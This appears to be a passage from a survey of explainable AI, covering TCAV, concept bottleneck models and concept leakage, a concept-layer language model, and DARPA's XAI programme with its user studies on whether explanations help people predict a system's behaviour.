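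To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. One network's captions were always correct, while the researchers replaced some or all of the others' captions with random words. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was higher too.

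This is a small example of prediction out of distribution, since the networks had trained only on captioned images and the scores indicated which networks would stay accurate without captions. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison slightly favours TCAV, because people had to interpret the maps, while the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the correct answer.

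Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the mild form, the score for a type of aneurysm was high, though doctors associate that sign with grade 2. The model often graded mild cases as 2. A doctor who saw the scores first could have predicted this error, but Kim and colleagues used them to explain an error they already knew about. TCAV scores also describe the effect of very small changes across a whole class, so they aren't enough to predict the grade the model will give a particular patient.

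### Building the concepts in

Searching for concepts after training works only if the network has learned them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead train a network to predict a fixed list of concepts and to base its answer only on those predictions. Researchers had already built such models for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate.

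In one of Koh and colleagues' two tasks, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-point scale. The first stage predicts ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second stage uses those ten values to predict the grade. In the other task, the first stage predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second stage uses them to choose among 200 species. Both tasks need training images that people have labelled with these concepts as well as the answer.

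There are three ways to train the stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values and sees the first stage's predictions only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the first stage learns first, and the second learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

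The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is close to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer doesn't have to represent the concepts.

Koh and colleagues compared the three with a standard network. The knee figures are the typical error in grades (the root mean square), and the bird figures are the share of photographs whose species the model misidentified.

| Training | Knee X-rays | Birds | Birds on changed backgrounds |
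|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On X-rays, the concept models were no less accurate than the standard network, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match it. On birds, the best concept model made about two and a half more mistakes per hundred photographs than the standard network. The concept models also predicted the concepts well. For birds, about 3% of these predictions were wrong, compared with 9% when the researchers trained simple classifiers to find the same concepts in the standard network's activations.

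For the last column, they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, so that all the robins might be against the sky, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A designer could have predicted that this would affect the concept models less. Many species have black wings, and each had a different background in training, so the background does little to help predict "black wings". The concept models were indeed less affected, but they still misidentified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the type of change.

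The bottleneck also makes some predictions about single cases very easy. In the bird model, the second stage is a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, so anyone who has the scores can calculate the answer, and what it would be if one score were different. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade. But the first stage is an ordinary neural network, and nobody can tell from the concept list which X-rays will make it detect a bone spur that isn't there.

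Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they corrected all ten, since its second stage had learned from true values. But in a jointly trained model with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with true values slightly increased the error. When they simplified the second stage of the knee model to a weighted sum, the model was about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, and they couldn't explain why. A designer could not have predicted from accuracy alone how well a model would respond to corrections.

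### When a concept score carries more than the concept

One reason corrections can backfire is leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts don't contain. Suppose two bird species both have black wings. The true value of "black wings" is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish them. But in joint training, the first stage may learn to output 0.92 for one species and 0.98 for the other, because the second stage can use the difference to identify the species. Someone reading the scores would see that both birds almost certainly have black wings, and might expect the same answer for both. If they then "corrected" 0.92 to 1, the model could switch to the other species.

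Independent training prevents the second stage from learning such a code, since it trains only on true values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the problem in other models, using datasets in which the concepts contain no information about the answer. A model that used only the concepts would have to guess and be right about half the time. The model was highly accurate when its scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but accuracy dropped to nearly 50% when the researchers rounded each score to yes or no.

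Leakage is possible even when the concept predictions are accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore measures it separately. With y for the answer, c for the true concept and ĉ for the model's score, the measure that *CBM-Bench* (2026) adopts from it is

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

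H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of it the concept removes. If the true wing colour removes 20% of the uncertainty about the species, and the model's score for wing colour removes 26%, the leakage is 0.06.

Low leakage doesn't always mean that a model's concept scores help people predict its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and finds average leakage of about 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.11 for the leakiest design and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to what the model will do.

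Another test gives each training image the concept labels of a different image. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that is still accurate after training on them must be getting information another way. The design proposed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of this leakage. A "label-free" model, which doesn't need people to label the concepts in each image, leaked strongly because its second stage could pick up the class from small differences in the scores.

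Rounding every score to yes or no is the simplest fix, but it hides the model's uncertainty, since a beak half hidden by a leaf must count as either hooked or not. The 2022 paper's solution is to run the first stage several times with random parts switched off, round the scores each time and average the resulting answers. Averaging unrounded scores brought the leakage back. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty during training for passing unnecessary information from the image to the concepts, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy than existing methods.

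A model can also carry the extra information in an unlabelled path beside the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models of this kind, whose training removes concept-related information from that path and encourages the model to rely on the concepts as far as possible. The concept scores then mean what their names suggest, but a person who reads only the scores misses some of the information that determines the answer.

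Some researchers doubt that leakage needs fixing, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts must get the missing information elsewhere or be less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines a model with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled activations in its bottleneck, and finds that traditional measures don't rate it as less interpretable. Experts can still correct the model's concepts by hand if its training prepares it for corrections. This is a good argument that people can steer leaky models. It is less convincing for prediction, because someone who knows the 22 concept values still has to account for the 500 unlabelled activations.

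### Language models with a concept layer

The problem of incomplete concept lists is extreme for text, since nobody can write down every concept a chatbot might need. Early concept-based text models dealt with narrower tasks. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) cites text classifiers from 2024 that use concepts proposed by a language model, and larger models from 2025 in which concepts support classification or control.

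In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a concept layer just before its output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests the concept layer doesn't reduce performance much. But models from different developers differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect.

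Most of the model works like any other language model. Before it scores the possible next tokens, however, it has to rewrite its activations as a sum, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

k̂ is the contribution of known concepts, which were labelled in the training text. Each known concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, weighted by strength. û is the same kind of sum for concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is a small correction for whatever the concepts leave out. Because the contributions add up, engineers can see how much each concept contributes to the activations behind a particular word, and can remove a concept and run the model again.

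The unlabelled part leaves room for concepts that nobody thought to list, but people have to work out afterwards what they are. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken characters. Network Dissection did the same kind of labelling for neurons, and here too a label that fits the strongest examples could miss much of what the concept responds to. In a June 2026 summary of its technical report, Guide Labs says that such models became more capable and more interpretable as it scaled them up over a thousandfold range of computing power.

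Guide Labs' main demonstration, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concerns control. Engineers take a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, identify the concepts that drove it and suppress them, which steers the model away from the instructions without retraining. Because the demonstration starts from an existing output, it tests explanation and repair. Testing prediction would require measuring how much better people predict the model's outputs when shown the active concepts.

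## The DARPA programme: its aims and the systems it funded

DARPA's four-year Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme partly funded the extended work on Network Dissection. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). The agency called for proposals in August 2016, started work with the chosen teams in May 2017 and finished the programme in 2021.

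### An aim about future behaviour

David Gunning managed the programme, and David Aha led its evaluation. About halfway through the programme, their paper *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they "will behave in the future". A printed chain of rules like MYCIN's would meet the first part of this definition. The other parts require knowledge that users can apply to cases the system hasn't handled yet.

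DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), shows why the military wanted explainable systems. Test operators try out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decide how to use it in later missions. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers expected, and opportunities arise to use the system on missions nobody planned. The operator therefore has to predict before a mission how the system will behave out of distribution.

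These operators would know a lot about drones and little about machine learning. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants to assume a user who was an expert in the subject but not in AI. An explanation had to give this user an understandable rationale for the system's decision, but it did not have to persuade them that the explanation was correct. A list of activations would not meet this requirement, so a team that wanted to use a network's internal representations had to translate them into terms the user could understand.

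The programme's measures also included how well users could predict a system's behaviour. Gunning's (2016) slides for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed five ways to test a user's mental model, which is the user's own picture of how the system works. One was "'What will it do' prediction", which is the same as forward simulation. Another was "'How do I intervene' prediction", which tests whether the user knows what to change to get a different result. The other three covered individual decisions, the model as a whole, and its strengths and weaknesses.

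### Three strategies and two kinds of problem

DARPA suggested three strategies, which differ in how they treat a network's internals. "Deep explanation" keeps the neural network but changes it or adds to it. Engineers might train the network to learn features people can recognise, match its existing neurons to concepts, or train a second network to write explanations of the first. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), the explanation for "downy woodpecker" is that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. But such an explanation may be plausible without reflecting how the first network reached its answer, so a reader can't be sure that the network would answer differently for a bird without the red spot.

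The "interpretable models" strategy replaces the opaque network with a model that has a readable structure, such as a list of rules learned from data or a diagram of causes and effects. "Model induction" keeps the original model, treats it as a black box and uses experiments to infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. DARPA's example was LIME. Model induction works on almost any system, but the simpler model may mispredict the original's behaviour on inputs unlike those in the experiments.

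Each team could work on data analytics, autonomy, or both. In data analytics, a system searches images, video and text and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who must decide which ones are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews the past missions of a simulated drone or other agent and decides which future tasks to give it. Prediction matters more directly in autonomy, because the operator has to commit to a mission before knowing its outcome, while the analyst can look at each recommendation before acting on it.

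Gunning told applicants to expect eight to twelve development teams, each with $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which at those rates would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

| Lead organisation | Problem area | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Networks made of readable modules, and further networks that describe hidden ones |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Causal models learned by experimenting on a trained system |
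| UCLA | Both | Graphs that break scenes and plans into parts |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | A few summary features for experts to name |
| PARC | Autonomy | A layer of symbols between a drone's networks and its user |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Agents with plans that people can inspect |
| SRI International | Analytics | Pictures of the evidence a network attends to |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Neurons matched to concepts |
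| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic in place of neural networks |
| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Training examples chosen to show what a model has inferred |

### EQUAS: turning neurons into sentences

Raytheon BBN's system, EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), answered questions about images. It relied on the discovery that some neurons respond to recognisable objects. Its team included Antonio Torralba of MIT, whose group developed Network Dissection.

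The first step in EQUAS was to match neurons to concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebars". When the network answered a question, EQUAS checked which of these neurons were active and turned their labels into a sentence. Gunning and Aha give the example of an explanation that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. EQUAS also highlighted the parts of the image linked to the neurons that most influenced the answer, retrieved similar cases from the training data, and gave reasons for rejecting other answers. Gunning's 2017 slides also include an "audit trail", a drawing of the most strongly activated path through the network to a particular output.

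The team wanted to know how well each kind of explanation helped people predict the system's answers. Someone who reads the bicycle sentence might expect a different answer if a bag hid the handlebars. That prediction is safe only if the labels are accurate and the sentence mentions most of what produced the answer. Overlap scores like those in Network Dissection leave a lot of room for error in the labels. The sentence may also omit too much. Suppose the wheel neurons add 3 points to the score for "bicycle", the handlebar neurons add 2, and dozens of neurons without labels add another 4. Hiding the handlebars reduces the score from 9 to 7. If the next-best answer, "wheelchair", has a score of 6, the answer will still be "bicycle". The explanation was true, but it left out almost half of the score and the competing answer.

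In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) recall that the team started with highlighted images, sentences and lists of feature names. After these static explanations had only limited benefits, the team moved towards ones that users could interact with.

### CAMEL: adding and removing concepts

A label shows at best that a neuron responds to a concept. To find out whether the concept affects the network's answer, researchers have to change the concept and check the answer again. Charles River Analytics built its system, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), around such experiments.

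In Gunning and Aha's description of CAMEL, the user defines concepts that make sense in the field, and the system looks for how the network's internal representation encodes them. It then systematically includes or removes the concepts, records how the output changes and fits a causal model to the results. It turns this causal model into a narrative about the main concepts and their influence. The team first tried CAMEL on a network that detects pedestrians.

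A causal model has to cover combinations of concepts because concepts can interact. Suppose a detector is 95% confident that an image contains a pedestrian. Removing the head reduces this to 85%, and removing the legs instead reduces it to 80%. But if either one is enough for the detector to recognise a pedestrian, removing both might reduce its confidence to 10%. Someone who had seen only the two separate experiments would probably expect about 70%, and would badly overestimate the detector's confidence when a pedestrian's head and legs are both out of view.

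The team also used CAMEL on game-playing agents, including one it trained on Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying out moves and adjusting its network according to the score. It seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning off at the last moment. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain such moves by finding out what would have changed them. For example, if the agent turned west to avoid an enemy, it should keep going straight when the enemy isn't there.

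CAMEL couldn't produce sensible explanations because the agent didn't respond consistently to changes to the game. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem lay in the agent. They tested it by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited and moving the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and had no general rule about enemies for CAMEL to explain.

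This failure still helped the researchers predict the agent's behaviour. Once they suspected that it had memorised its moves, they could expect it to do badly on altered boards, and it did. They found the same weakness in other games and with other learning algorithms, though varied training helped. In CoinRun, a game built to provide many different levels, one algorithm coped with 90% of new levels after training on 10,000 variants, and another with 80%.

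For later agents, Druce and colleagues trained a separate causal model to predict the agent's actions from facts about the game that a player would recognise, such as the number of enemies nearby. They chose this approach because people think about changes in the world, while a network's inputs are often pixels. A driver might want to know whether a car would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothes, and altering a few pixels can give a misleading answer. This version of CAMEL did not read the network's internal representation, and the researchers left adding the activations of the agent's layers to future work.

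Druce and colleagues had trouble choosing what to tell the user, even with an accurate causal model, because many different changes could alter the same action. They compare this to explaining why some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people consider only the gardener's failure relevant. The researchers had no general method for automatically choosing which change to mention.

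### UCLA's graphs of scenes and plans

UCLA's team wanted the system's main representation to be readable from the start. The team used parse graphs, which break down a scene the way a grammar diagram breaks down a sentence. A graph for a security video might split "person enters building" into a person, a door and a sequence of movements, and then the person into body parts. The graphs also recorded the order of events and what caused what, and attached probabilities to uncertain parts.

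One half of the system, the "performer", built a graph of the scene or a plan for a task. The other half, the "explainer", answered questions about it in a dialogue by working out what the user wanted to know and finding the relevant part of the graph. It could explain how the parts led to a conclusion, what would have happened after a different action, and why the system chose one action over another. The team demonstrated the system on networks of video cameras, on robots in virtual reality and in a driving game.

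A parse graph makes some predictions easy. If the graph for "person enters building" requires an open door, a user can predict that the system won't report an entry while the door is shut. But the lowest parts of the graph came from a neural network's features. If that network mistook a coat on a hook for a person, the graph would give a coherent but wrong account of the scene, and the user couldn't have used the graph to predict which coats would cause the error. The concept models that grade knee X-rays have the same weakness.

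### Oregon State's features for experts to name

Oregon State's team started with a hand-written program that leaves some decisions open. In a strategy game, the programmer might specify that the agent should attack but not which enemy. Reinforcement learning then trains a neural network for each open decision. The hand-written code is readable, so only these networks need explaining.

To explain a network, the team trained a small "explanation network" alongside it. This compresses the activations from one layer of the original network into a few numbers, called x-features, and uses a weighted sum of them to reproduce the original network's output. It is trained to match that output while using few x-features at a time and keeping them independent of one another. Experts then identify and name what activates each x-feature.

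Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, tried the method on a network that identifies birds. For each of 12 species, they reduced 4,096 activations to five x-features. Accuracy stayed the same for 11 species and rose slightly for the other, so the five x-features kept nearly all the information the network needed to recognise these birds in ordinary photographs. The explanation network might not match the original on unusual photographs.

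For each photograph, the researchers then picked out the smallest group of x-features that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score. If five x-features contribute 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two supply 9 out of 10 points and the rest are dropped. On average, this left one to three x-features per photograph. For each of these, the software highlighted the part of the bird responsible, and five people sorted the highlighted images into groups and named them.

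For most species, people left about 20% to 40% of the highlighted images without a name, often because the highlighting fell on the background or the edge of the picture. Most of the five people could fully name fewer than half of the explanations. When two people had both named an image, their groups matched for 78% of images. However, the most common name for an x-feature covered only about half of the images in which it mattered, so someone who knew that an x-feature was active would often be wrong about which part of the bird it was responding to.

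Summaries for whole species were more useful for predicting failures. Under one person's names, "eye" was the complete explanation for 45 of the 51 black-capped vireo photographs. A birdwatcher who saw this might expect the network to have trouble when a leaf hides the vireo's eye. Highlighted backgrounds were also a warning, since a network that uses the background may fail when the bird is in a different setting.

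### COGLE: predicting a drone's missions

PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, built an interface specifically for predicting a system's behaviour. Its system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), controlled a simulated drone. "Common ground" refers to the idea that the user and the system should first share a vocabulary. If the drone's network distinguishes kinds of terrain that pilots have no word for, an explanation that uses those distinctions won't help a pilot.

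COGLE had three layers. In the bottom layer, neural networks learned to fly the drone and formed general patterns from its situations and actions. The middle layer linked these patterns to symbols that people can use, using ACT-R, a psychological model of human thinking. It arranged the drone's knowledge in levels, with long-range actions above local ones. The top layer presented this knowledge to the user.

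For a past mission, the user saw a map that divided the flight into segments, each with its own explanation. For a future mission, other tools let the user examine the drone's competencies and predict its performance. Suppose the drone can follow a river and land on flat ground but has never learned to land on a slope. An operator could predict trouble on a mission that ends on a hillside, even if nobody has tested it. Such predictions are reliable only if the competencies in the middle layer match what the networks will do. If the drone has learned to land only on the particular flat fields in its simulator, as the Amidar agent learned only particular boards, an operator who relies on "can land on flat ground" will expect too much of it.

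### How DARPA planned to test the explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's evaluator. In the first 18 months, the teams tested their systems on problems they had proposed themselves. For the remaining 30 months, DARPA planned to give all the teams in an area common problems, varied so that no team could build a system for one particular test. The evaluators later dropped the common problems to allow a wider range of work, which makes the teams' results harder to compare.

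A separate psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), advised on how to measure explanations. One member was William Clancey, who had tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the others as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. DARPA had also asked for a computer model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. That proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

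In IHMC's account, a good explanation corrects the user's mental model, and a better mental model helps the user do the task. The user may trust or distrust the system at first, but gradually learns when to rely on it. The evaluators could measure each step separately:

- satisfaction, from users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation was;
- the mental model, from tests of understanding and of predictions in new situations;
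- task performance, from how well users did the job the system was meant to support;
- trust, from whether users relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

Teams could earn "extra credit" if users were able to find and correct the system's errors, which DARPA thought was beyond most current methods.

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, but a user can like an explanation and still predict the system's behaviour badly. The psychology team's *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complicated causes and effects. It therefore discusses ways to find out what a user's mental model is, such as asking users to draw a diagram of how the system works and comparing it with an expert's.

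Gunning and Aha planned to compare four groups of users to find out where any improvement came from. Three groups would use the explainable system, with no explanations, partial explanations or full explanations. The fourth would use a leading system that wasn't explainable. Suppose the groups made 62, 66, 70 and 69 correct decisions out of 100, in that order. Full explanations would have improved decisions by 8 points, and partial explanations by 4. But people using the opaque system would have done nearly as well as those given full explanations, so most of the 8-point gain would only have made up for using a weaker model. Without the fourth group, researchers couldn't have seen this.

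### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The comparison with an opaque system mattered because DARPA had assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. In its call for proposals, it wrote that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. DARPA therefore planned to fund a range of methods so that future developers could choose how much of one to give up for the other.

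Gunning's slides illustrated the idea with a graph that had accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Neural networks were high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees were the reverse, and other methods were in between. The graph plotted no measurements, and the label on the explainability axis included the word "notional". Explainability had no agreed unit. Ten years later, Billa and colleagues declined to rank types of model by interpretability because no consistent and objective comparison exists.

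In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin called the graph fictional and asked whether it was fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts, can draw on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, so anyone can work out its prediction for a new defendant in seconds.

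The best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because readable models are a subset of all possible models. This objection doesn't refute Rudin's argument, which is about the size of the gap in accuracy. If a great many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are likely to be simple. When data are scarce, a simple model may even do better on new cases, because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

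A stronger reply is that many tasks have inputs that aren't meaningful individually. A single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph contains a dog, so a short list of rules about pixels won't work. Rudin answered that people can build readable networks for images too, such as one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. The evidence on the accuracy of readable image models is mixed, because Koh and colleagues' concept models lost accuracy on birds but not on knee X-rays.

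Recent work on tables of data mostly supports Rudin. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. It concentrated on generalised additive models, which calculate a score as

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each input x has its own curve f, and b is a constant. For a loan, a user could look up the applicant's income on one curve and debts on another, then add the two values. The curves can take almost any shape, so these models are more flexible than an ordinary weighted sum, but people can still inspect each curve separately.

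Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, a type of additive model and a method that searches for formulas usually performed best. When the task was to choose between two categories, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, so no fixed order like the one in DARPA's graph would have fitted the results. Methods designed to find very compact models took significantly longer to train. The study compared readable methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how much less accurate they are than opaque ones, and it didn't test whether people could predict the models' answers.

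The trade-off does not hold in general, so a bank or court with a table of meaningful data should try a readable model before assuming that it will be less accurate. DARPA, however, preferred problems involving video, images and simulated drones, where Rudin's case is weakest and opaque networks had come to perform better. Even there, the programme's managers said in 2021, they had found cases in which training a system to produce explanations improved its performance by giving it additional guidance about what to learn.

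Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximise when a person has to work with the system. Druce and colleagues suggest that a less capable AI that behaves simply and consistently could be a better teammate than a more capable one with complicated behaviour. If an operator knows that a drone always fails on slopes, they can keep it away from them, and it may lose fewer missions than a drone that fails half as often but unpredictably.

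## The DARPA programme: what its user studies found

An operator can keep a drone away from slopes only after learning that it fails on them. The programme's teams and some other DARPA-funded researchers ran user studies to test whether explanations teach people about such failures. Explanations often made no measurable difference to people's predictions, but in a few studies they helped people understand when a system would fail.

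### Predicting answers to questions about pictures

Visual question answering models answer questions about photographs, such as what colour the umbrella is. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), funded in part by DARPA, tested how well people could predict one of these models. In one task, people predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and in the other they predicted its exact answer.

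The researchers recruited 280 people online. Each saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some people learned after each practice prediction whether they had been right. Some also saw an explanation, either a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers) or one of two kinds of heat map showing which parts of the photograph influenced the model's answer.

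| Task | Simple guess | People without feedback | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| What exactly will it answer? | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

The simple guess in the first task is that the model is always right, and in the second that it gives its most common answer to the question. Practice with feedback improved people's predictions a lot, because the model's answers followed patterns that people could learn from 50 examples. For instance, when asked if it was raining, the model usually answered "no" whatever the photograph showed. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to people's predictions, with or without feedback.

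The study spread 280 people over two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the heat maps seem to have contained information that people failed to use. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy from the question and the photograph, and with 73% when one kind of heat map replaced the photograph, though it had far more training examples than the participants did. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

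A study from SRI International, which led one of the programme's teams, and UC San Diego was more favourable. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people how well a model handled four types of question: actions, attributes such as colour, objects, and counting. Each person saw 100 examples in blocks of four, one of each type, and ranked the types after every block. The researchers compared these rankings with the model's real accuracy on each type, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.8 for one that swaps two neighbouring types.

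The study covered an older model and a newer one, with ten people in each group. For the newer model, the final correlation was 0.92 among people who saw heat maps and 0.61 among those who didn't. For the older model, the figures were 0.81 and 0.76, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the newer model's gain comes from its comparison group, which did worse than the older model's comparison group even though neither saw heat maps. People ranked the types after seeing the model's answers, so the study measured how well they judged its strengths. Such judgment should help with prediction, but the study didn't ask them to predict answers to new questions.

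### Four ways to explain a game-playing agent

Oregon State's team ran a longer series of studies on agents that play strategy games. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friendly forts or towns. The researchers kept the game small because a commercial strategy game offers so many possible moves that participants would each notice different things.

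The agent had learned to estimate the total future score from each attack, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate. The researchers trained it to split each estimate into six types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the attack and c is the type of reward. Suppose one attack has an estimate of +90 for destroying an enemy fort and −40 for damage to a friendly one, and another has +60 and −5. The totals are 50 and 55, so the agent chooses the second attack. The totals alone don't show why, but a bar for each type of reward makes it clear that the second attack puts friends at less risk.

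The other explanation was a saliency map. To make one, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much the agent's estimate moved. The more the estimate moved, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

The study had 124 participants, none of them computer science students. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants followed the agent through 14 decisions and predicted each attack before they saw it and any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

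People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Judging from the test statistic, the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, so it had learned to expect penalties for harming them even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

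Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with experience. On two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. On three others, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. One person with no explanation correctly predicted an attack, reasoning simply that the target had the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

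In the team's later summary of the series, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report that reward bars helped with prediction more than saliency maps did, though the results were very inconsistent. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) published a reanalysis, *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, and found no significant difference between the four groups.

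Koujalgi and colleagues suspected that marking each prediction right or wrong had hidden a benefit, so they gave partial credit based on the agent's estimates. For the first decision, its estimates for the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second-best attack was 59 points off, and someone who predicted the third-best was 315 off. Even with this finer measure, the groups' results differed by about as much as chance would produce.

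### An agent that looks ahead

Dodge and colleagues suggested that people couldn't form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. It had learned how good each attack was, but not what would happen afterward. The team therefore built a second agent that predicted the consequences of its moves. It played a game based on StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops that march along two lanes and attack each other's bases.

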